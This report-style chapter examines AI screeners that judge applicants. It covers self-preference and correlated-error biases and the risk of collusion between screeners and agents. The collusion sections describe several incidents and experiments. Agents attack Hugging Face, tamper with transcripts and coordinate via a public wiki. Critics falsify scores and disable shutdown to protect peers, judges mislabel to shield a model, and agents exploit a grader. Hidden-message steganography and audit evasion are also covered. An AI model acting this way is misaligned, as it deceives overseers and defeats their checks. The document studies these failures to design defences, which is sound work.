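An AI screener can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. It may rate an application more highly because a language model wrote it. If a project adds a second screener as a check, both may make the same mistake.

### Human prose against model prose

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a preference with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between a human's description and a model's description of the same item. They saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. A group of people made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's text.

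| Item | Models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If the models preferred GPT-4's text only because it was better written, people should have chosen it about as often. People did tend to prefer it for papers and films, so part of the models' preference there probably reflects quality. For products, people usually preferred the human's version, whereas the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. With text from the weaker GPT-3.5, the gap disappeared for films but was still large for products, where the models chose the AI's text 66% of the time and people 29%. The human comparison used only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

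*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether the models favoured their own text or any model's text. After adjusting for the fact that some models write more appealing text and some choose model text more readily, models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than expected. That difference could easily be chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Text that appeals to one model appeals to the others, so a seller would not need to know which model a purchasing agent runs on. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses an interest in the question. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

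In hiring, such a preference could put people who write their own applications at a disadvantage. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite the summaries at the top of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human's. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other signs of quality, the major models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the gap between the two selection rates, so 82% means that a model picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's 9%.

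In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose résumés were written by the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Two simple changes cut this bias by 17% to 63%. One was to tell the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and the other was to have it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text.

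Both experiments compared honest descriptions of the same thing, so they don't show that a screener would admit a malicious agent because it writes well. The more direct risk is that an AI screener may rank newcomers who wrote their own pull request descriptions lower than they deserve, so a maintainer who reads only the top of the list may miss them.

### Judges and their own work

It is harder to establish whether a model favours its own text over another model's. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries. According to Xu and colleagues' account of the study, models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own.

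But a judge can also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. If it got a maths problem wrong and then has to compare its answer with a correct one, it may be guessing, and a guess will land on its own answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge picks the other model's answer just as often, it isn't favouring its own.

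They reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own summary 47% to 49% of the time when GPT-5 had judged it inferior, but it picked other models' inferior summaries even more often. Some larger models still clearly preferred their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers to maths problems 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers.

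Newer models also show the effect, sometimes strongly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To control for quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven gave that same answer. The table shows results for five of the eight models. The average places are calculated from the published differences and from how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

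| Model | Average place from its own model | Average place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

On average, the eight models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Every model did this, and they can't all be right. Claude Opus 5 put itself first nearly every time, but the other models also ranked it highly, so self-preference accounts for only about one place. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other models ranked them in the middle.

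The small differences are less convincing. A judge that ranks partly at random pulls every answer towards the middle, which helps answers that belong near the bottom. That could explain the 0.3-place difference for Qwen 3.8 27B, but not the 2.9-place difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already placed its answers near the middle.

The effect appeared even when the judges didn't know who had written an answer, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria made no real difference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference also persists when judges check answers against specific criteria, and that it is stronger for outputs the judge recognises as its own. Style and familiar ways of reasoning are a plausible cause, since a model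 is likely to write the kind of answer it would rate highly. In the test by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places higher. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results don't show which judges came closest to a doctor's opinion.

Models from the same company may also favour each other. In his survey of the field, Żatuchin cites experiments in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points, even when their own work was excluded. He also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. A project would have to measure the effect for the model it uses. An agent that runs on the same model as the screener may rank higher without trying to manipulate anything.

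### Three judges, one mistake

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel dilutes any one model's preference for itself, but it catches more malicious applicants only if its members make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of malicious applicants, and a project follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses an applicant only when at least two judges happen to miss the same one:

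3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the panel misses 2.8%. Now suppose that on 60% of cases all three judges share one verdict, because they respond to the same features in the same way, and that they judge independently on the rest. On the shared cases, the panel is no better than a single judge:

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.028 = 0.071

It now misses 7.1%. The project could instead refuse anyone flagged by at least one judge, accepting more false alarms, but shared verdicts weaken that rule even more.

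| Rule | Missed if judges are independent | Missed if they share 60% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Refuse if any of three objects | 0.1% | 6.0% |

More judges would hardly help. Under majority vote, five would miss 6.3% of malicious applicants, and no number of them could get below 6%. A unanimous pass is also much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Out of 1,000 malicious applicants, three independent judges would unanimously pass one, while the judges who share verdicts would unanimously pass 60.

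Real judges do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a question set answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would match 33% of the time. On a set answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. (The 60% in the example measures something else, the share of all verdicts that the judges have in common.)

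Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

Shared mistakes also distort scores. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, and it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, so leaving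 a judge's own work out of the test is not enough to make it neutral.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel is worth, using this formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

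Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, because weaker judges with similar weaknesses could outvote it. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People themselves disagreed strongly on a third of the items, which helps explain the low accuracy.

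Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

The correlation in the three-judge example is 0.6. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 would give a miss rate of 5.6%, and 0.21 would give 4.3%. So if the judges are equally good, a panel is still clearly better than one judge, but it misses 1.5 to 2 times as many malicious applicants as a panel of independent judges would.

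Hossain and colleagues point out that developers often train and test their models in similar ways, so a model from another company may add little. A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

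The judges on a panel also usually receive the same material, so adding two more models would not have revealed MJ Rathbun's personality instructions. A check that uses different evidence, such as running the code in isolation, should add more than another reading of the same text. Low agreement, as among ClawHub's scanners, can mean that each scanner finds problems the others miss, though it makes it harder for a registry to give one answer.

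Shared mistakes also affect unrelated projects. The earlier figure of a 91% chance that an attacker gets past at least one of ten projects' screeners, when each catches 79% of attacks, assumed independent reviews. If all ten projects use the same screener and it always gives the same verdict on a given attack, the chance falls to 21%, but an attack that works on one project works on all ten.

Shared mistakes can also shut out honest applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Any good method would no doubt have rejected some of these applicants for being weak, but the others couldn't get around one model's mistake by applying elsewhere.

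### Cases unlike the test cases

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a test set. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) did this for 37 models, using 534 examples of chatbot output in categories such as malicious code, personal information and successful attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models agreed closely with the labels. However, one person wrote all the labels, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could mislead the judges. They also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked some of the harmful material, which could also happen to a model that screens for malicious submissions.

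Good results on a test set may not carry over to new kinds of cases. Earlier studies had found that specialised safety judges agreed well with people about which chatbot answers were harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges on answers that researchers had obtained from four chatbots using five attack methods. People had labelled 6,642 of these answers as harmful or harmless. On samples with equal numbers of each, the judges did only slightly better than chance, with three of them right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time.

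The attacks had distorted some of the answers, and the chatbots wrote in a different style from those in the original tests. When judging answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate for a Llama model and 58% accurate for a Gemma model. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem.

These figures exaggerate how badly a judge would do on everything it reads, because the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had called harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The four judges are also small and fairly old, so a current frontier model would probably do better on the same answers. But it could still do worse on unfamiliar cases than its test results suggest.

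One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at a request and keeps an answer that a judge calls harmful. More attempts give the judge more chances to wrongly call an answer harmful, and the attack keeps those mistakes along with any real successes. In one comparison it seemed the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false positives. Similarly, if an agent keeps revising a pull request until an AI reviewer accepts it, it selects for the reviewer's mistakes, even if its operator means no harm.

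For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels, so their agreement couldn't be used to tell which verdicts were wrong. The judge that was right 54% of the time overall was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three had all misjudged. A majority vote would have made these errors look more certain.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For a screener, those examples would need to include recent attacks and honest work by recent agents. Maintainers would also have to keep adding examples, because each new model that applicants use can change what their submissions look like.

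### How human reviewers compare

People disagree too. Each of Kohli's items had labels from 100 people, who on some items split almost evenly between the three possible answers. People also show a form of self-preference. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers favour candidates whose knowledge and traits resemble their own.

People agree much more on clearer questions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 of their hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a review of healthcare studies, which found that AI judges also match clinicians well on objective criteria, such as whether a statement is factually correct, and can agree with clinicians nearly as much as clinicians agree with each other.

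AI judges are not always consistent, either. Żatuchin examined 27 of the runs in which models chose between human and AI text. In the median run, the order of the two texts decided the choice for 40% of the items. Asking again with the order reversed exposes this problem, and it is easier to ask a model twice than to ask a tired maintainer twice.

The clearest advantage of human reviewers is that their mistakes overlap less. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority opinion of the same annotators decided which answers were correct, so a misunderstanding shared by most of them didn't count as a mistake.

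A person can therefore be a better second reviewer than another AI, even if that person misses more. Suppose a project refuses anyone whom either of two reviewers flags. Two AI judges that each miss 10% of malicious applicants and share 60% of their verdicts would both miss 6.4%. If a person who misses 20% replaces one of them, and the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the pair misses only 2%. The real figure would be higher, because a well-disguised attack is likely to fool both. But the person would still be the better choice unless they missed more than 64% of the malicious applicants that the AI had missed. That could happen if they read the AI's favourable verdict first and went along with it.

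## Could the screener and the applicants collude?

A screener that shares an applicant's blind spots will pass some bad applications by mistake. It might also knowingly pass one that it should reject. The researchers who uncovered the German wiki incident, quoted by Murtuza, used the word collusion for agents that cooperate to gain an advantage "in a way their developers did not intend". Most of the evidence on whether a screener would collude is indirect, because it comes from agents in other roles and from experiments in which one model had to judge another.

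### What each kind of collusion needs

Suppose a seller's agent with a poor record applies to a marketplace that uses an AI screener. In an *explicit agreement*, the two exchange messages. The seller's agent might offer to recommend the marketplace's screening service to its own clients in return for approval, and the screener might accept. The screener understands the offer and chooses to take it, unlike the victim of a prompt injection. The two need a way to send messages in both directions, some way of knowing who they are dealing with, and a benefit for both. The applicant can always send messages in its application, because the screener has to read it, and the screener can reply through its verdict and any attached explanation.

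*Tacit coordination* needs no messages. If two agents regularly review each other's work, each may learn that harsh reviews draw harsh reviews in return, and both may become lenient. This requires them to meet repeatedly, see what the other did, and recognise each other when they meet again.

Two copies of one model can also make the same choice without communicating or knowing about each other. An applicant's agent might decide that a project's rule about disclosing AI use is pointless and ignore it. A screener running on the same model might notice the omission, take the same view of the rule, and let the application through. The result for the maintainers is the same as if the two had cooperated, and blocking messages between them would not have prevented it.

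| | Channel | Mutual recognition | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Messages both ways | Yes | Yes, or a trade |
| Tacit coordination | None, but each sees the other's conduct | Yes, over repeated dealings | Both gain from leniency |
| Same choice by copies | None | None | Yes, from shared training |

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible, and an agent stuck on one left a message asking the others for ideas. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that grew from that request. They sent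 more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

The agents mostly wanted a passing score. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about or reach the program that would score them, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

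Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part. But one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

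No agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling one. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one.

The agents also had trouble knowing whom they were dealing with. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Explicit agreement among strangers is difficult for agents too, although these agents began solving the problem within days.

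Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI attributes part of the cause to training. OpenAI trains agents to work under the direction of other agents, which may have made them more willing to drop their own task for one the group assigned. If so, a screener with the same training might defer to a confident applicant as though it were a colleague.

A serious objection to the findings about motives is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, because they could not read so many long transcripts themselves. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The number of messages comes from logs and is harder to distort. The weakest findings are about what the agents did *not* do, such as that they rarely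 thought about hiding from people, because a sympathetic reader would miss the passages that contradict them.

In a sense, though, GPT-5.6 Sol was screening other agents, including copies of itself, and it found a lot of incriminating material. That is some evidence that agents don't automatically protect each other, but the investigators were watching and could check what it quoted.

Critics also questioned the investigators' independence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI set the terms of the review and gave the team only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate to give them access.

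### The German wiki

The wiki incident began earlier, and its agents also identified themselves as OpenAI's. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents started posting on the little-used programming wiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed and began deleting their pages on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. The agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had intervened, apart from one more short burst of activity at the start of July.

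The agents made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Their research tasks seem to have had time limits, so an agent that had found an answer could save the others time by posting it. The investigators describe at least one agent that let its own task suffer to help another that had fallen behind. The moderator had to restore the wiki's front page at least nine times.

Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan, so these agents could easily recognise each other. They also wrote in plain language, so the investigators could tell from the posts that the agents were cooperating, although Murtuza's later timing test suggested otherwise.

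There may have been more such places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, much of the evidence was unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki by then.

### Peers are not gatekeepers

In both incidents the agents were peers with similar tasks. An agent usually lost little by sharing an answer, and it could expect useful answers in return. A screener has a different task from the applicants, and it normally gains nothing when a bad applicant gets in. In the ExploitGym tests, the closest thing to a screener was the scoring program, and the agents tried to deceive it rather than recruit it. So these incidents are good evidence that applicants may cooperate against a screener, but much weaker evidence that the screener would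 join them.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, comes closer to collusion. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant a backdoor in an open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer, a human, refused. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. This was an attempt to manipulate those systems, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that any of them knowingly cooperated.

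The same agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An applicant's failed attempt can therefore leave the next applicant an account with some history, even if the two never run at the same time.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access, so it can't say how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

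### Hidden messages and high prices

A screener and an applicant might be able to hide a deal from an overseer by using *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside another, harmless-looking one. For example, a seller's agent could agree with a partner that "fast" stands for 0 and "quick" for 1. Forty such choices in a long product description could pick out one number from about a trillion, which is plenty for a secret identifier.

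*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) extended the study of this problem to language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises its experiments, in which models that had not been trained in steganography could pass hidden messages while an equally capable model watched. Larger models did this better, and models succeeded more often when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A screener that remembered earlier dealings with an applicant could share such knowledge with it, while an auditor who saw only one application would not have it.

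Collusion detection works best on known methods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a detector that examines models' internal activity. It identified collusion perfectly on the kinds of scheme it had learned from, but did substantially worse on others. A marketplace could not use it on a stranger's agent, because it could not see that agent's internal activity. The survey also describes agents that coordinated through true and individually harmless statements, which contained no hidden messages for a steganography detector to find. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, therefore measures what the agents do and also uses an LLM judge to read their messages.

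These experiments are mainly about ability. A screener able to hide a message still needs a reason to send one.

Pricing experiments provide evidence that AI agents can coordinate tacitly. Economists had shown that simple trial-and-error algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, then had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude. Part of the reason was concern about starting a price war, since an agent that expects its rival to match any cut has little to gain from cutting. Small changes to apparently innocent phrases in the instructions changed the prices substantially.

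Screening a stranger once is very different from setting prices every day, because the applicant has no earlier conduct for the screener to reward and the two may never deal with each other again. But on an agent marketplace, the same agents could meet repeatedly as buyers, sellers and raters. An agent that gives a partner an honest two-star rating on Monday may need a rating from that partner on Thursday. The ratings that a screener relies on could therefore become too generous even if no rater was fake.

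Training also affects how readily models collude. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

Agents do not always get along, either. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents with conflicting goals shared a codebase and often escalated to sabotaging each other. Anthropic also finds that agents still struggle to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals.

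### Will a model protect another model?

Several experiments have had one model judge another, which is much closer to a screener's position. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which a "critic" model had to grade another model's work or manage the files where that model was stored. If the critic did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the critic to prevent this.

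All seven models in the study sometimes did so anyway. Some raised the other model's score above the shutdown threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records described a good working relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

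*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five models and found the same general pattern, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across the four models tested, the critics protected humans about as much as AIs, which suggests that the behavior does not come from loyalty among AIs.

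So the critics may have been reacting more to the severe consequence and the friendly history than to the fact that the other party was an AI. A screener's decisions would usually have milder consequences, since closing a pull request doesn't shut anyone down, and it would usually have less history with the applicant. But a screener told that its verdict will permanently ban a long-standing contributor might become lenient, whether the contributor was a person or a program.

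*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an AI judge knowingly returning a false verdict. The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to do something it was told to do, such as help with mass surveillance. They then asked other models to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", because Sonnet had refused.

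In the standard version, the researchers told the judge in the prompt that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. A truthful label would therefore discourage conduct that the judge might approve of. They also tried reversing the consequence, defining the labels more strictly, and letting the judge decline. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the wrong label.

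| Version | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Consequence reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with stricter definitions | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts and the correct answer were the same throughout, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the errors in the first row. The judges' written reasoning supports this, since some acknowledged that Sonnet had refused but chose the other label because of the consequences of the correct one. A shared aim was enough for the judge to protect the other model without exchanging any messages with it.

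Judges from other companies gave the wrong label much less often, 1.1% to 14.4% of the time in the standard version. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly and did not search as hard for subjects that were sensitive for the other models. The judges were also protecting a refusal to do harm, and a model with those values has no obvious reason to protect a backdoor. The greater danger is an applicant that breaks a project's rules for a reason the screener finds sympathetic.

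With the stricter definitions, though, Mythos Preview returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. This is a good way for a screener to fail, as long as the surrounding software sends such cases to a person and doesn't treat a missing verdict as approval.

### Agents that objected

Models can also oppose one another's cheating. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how Google DeepMind had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, work on 71 mathematical problems. DeepMind told the agents that the system would detect and reject any cheating. After about an hour, with 37 problems solved, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34.

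Nine agents used the trick readily, and five more hesitated but then joined in. Another 24, nearly two-thirds of the 38 that had to choose, refused and protested. The remaining 62 never noticed the trick. One objector demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats and stopped work until they did, and another protested on the public board. All 100 agents were copies of one model under the same rules, yet they chose differently, probably because each had seen different messages and made different progress. Two copies may be likely to make the same choice, but neither the copies nor anyone else can count on it.

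The protests achieved nothing. Nobody was reading the channel for complaints, and the honest agents had no power to remove a false proof.

Many of DeepMind's agents objected, whereas almost none of OpenAI's even thought of reporting the attack on Hugging Face. Selection may be one reason. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, whereas DeepMind's agents came across the trick during their ordinary work. DeepMind had also given its agents a place to complain, while some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had none. The models and tasks differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison which reason matters most. Still, a reporting channel takes little effort to provide, and it could let a screener report an applicant's offer of a deal.

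### Does the threat of an audit keep a screener honest?

A simple argument suggests that audits should be enough. Let *g* be what the screener gains by colluding, *p* the chance that an audit exposes it, and *L* what it then loses. Collusion doesn't pay if

g < p × L

Suppose the screener would gain 2 points by colluding and lose 50 if exposed, and audits expose one case of collusion in ten. The expected loss is 5 points, which is more than the gain, so the screener should stay honest. The chance of exposure, *p*, is lower than the share of cases audited, because auditors miss some collusion. If they check one case in ten and recognise collusion half the time, *p* is only 5%.

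The argument assumes that the screener counts only its own gains and has something to lose. If it also gives some weight, *a*, to a benefit *B* for other agents, the condition becomes

g + aB < p × L

All the numbers here are invented. In the table, the benefit to the others adds 4 points to the gain. A screener that believes it has already failed has only 5 points left to lose.

| Screener | Total gain | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed |
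|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own result | 2 | 50 | Over 4% |
| Also values the others' benefit | 6 | 50 | Over 12% |
| Counts only its own result, but believes it has failed | 2 | 5 | Over 40% |
| Values the others' benefit and believes it has failed | 6 | 5 | No chance is high enough |

The Hugging Face incident involved agents of the last kind. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances but might teach the group something about the scorer. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their result. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated before it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others, near the end of their budgets, ran risky experiments whose results they would never see, and described this as altruistic.

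The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Deterrence had some effect on it, but threatening an agent's own score is a poor way to control a group whose members will give up their scores for each other.

The agents could also try to change *p*. They believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI was running no such check, and the answers they had worked out within hours would have earned full marks. Their belief in the check kept them from simply submitting those answers, but it also led them to look for ways to falsify their own records and learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with them,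 and about 7% managed it in small tests.

An empty threat can quickly stop deterring agents. Some of DeepMind's agents saw the grader accept false proofs and concluded, correctly at the time, that the warning about detection was a bluff.

It is also unclear what a screener loses when an audit catches it being dishonest. A dishonest human reviewer may lose a job and a reputation. An AI screener's work may end when it returns a verdict, and being replaced later would matter to it only if its aims extend beyond that case. Some of the critics in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study graded honestly when they believed people were watching and falsified scores when they believed nobody was. A screener may therefore behave honestly when it expects an audit, but that is weak evidence that its verdicts are honest the rest of the time.

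Audits are still worth having, because they can reveal a bad screener and let its operator replace it. But the operator shouldn't assume that the prospect of an audit will keep the screener honest.

### Making collusion harder

The screener can run on a different model from the applicants, and Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family. This should help most against copies of one model that make the same choice, although models from different companies also share many errors. It does less against explicit agreement, because agents from different companies can read each other's English, and two different OpenAI models worked together on the message board. A marketplace open to everyone will also receive some applicants that run on the screener's model, whichever model it picks.

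Another defense is to hide the applicant's identity so that the screener is less likely to recognize it. Ordinary software can remove names, greetings and any mention of the model before the screener reads the application. A second program could reword the applicant's description, which would destroy a message hidden in word choices, such as "fast" instead of "quick". Rewording would not remove a message hidden in the facts, and code is hard to reword without changing what it does.

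Using a fresh copy of the screener for each review, with no memory of earlier applicants, would also make tacit coordination harder. But an account's history is often the best evidence against it, as it was in BewAIre's second-stage review of hackerbot-claw. One compromise is to have ordinary software check the history and give the screener a few facts, such as the account's age, but not its name.

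The operator can also avoid telling the screener what will happen to the applicant. Lynch and colleagues' results suggest asking only a narrow factual question, such as whether a change sends data to an outside address. Even without an explanation of the consequences, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls. The operator can also let the screener decline cases and have a person read them, so that a reluctant screener has an alternative to lying.

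*Planted test cases* are applications that the operator writes and knows to be bad. Some could include an offer to the screener, to test whether it accepts, ignores or reports the offer. If a screener would accept one such offer in ten, 20 test cases with offers have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. If it would accept one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, and the operator would need about 300 of these cases to reach 95%.

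Those figures assume that the screener can't tell planted cases from real ones, and models are getting better at recognising tests. A screener with a secret arrangement might also respond only to its partner's signal, which the operator doesn't know and so can't include in a test. Planted cases are therefore much better at measuring a general willingness to collude than at detecting a particular secret arrangement.

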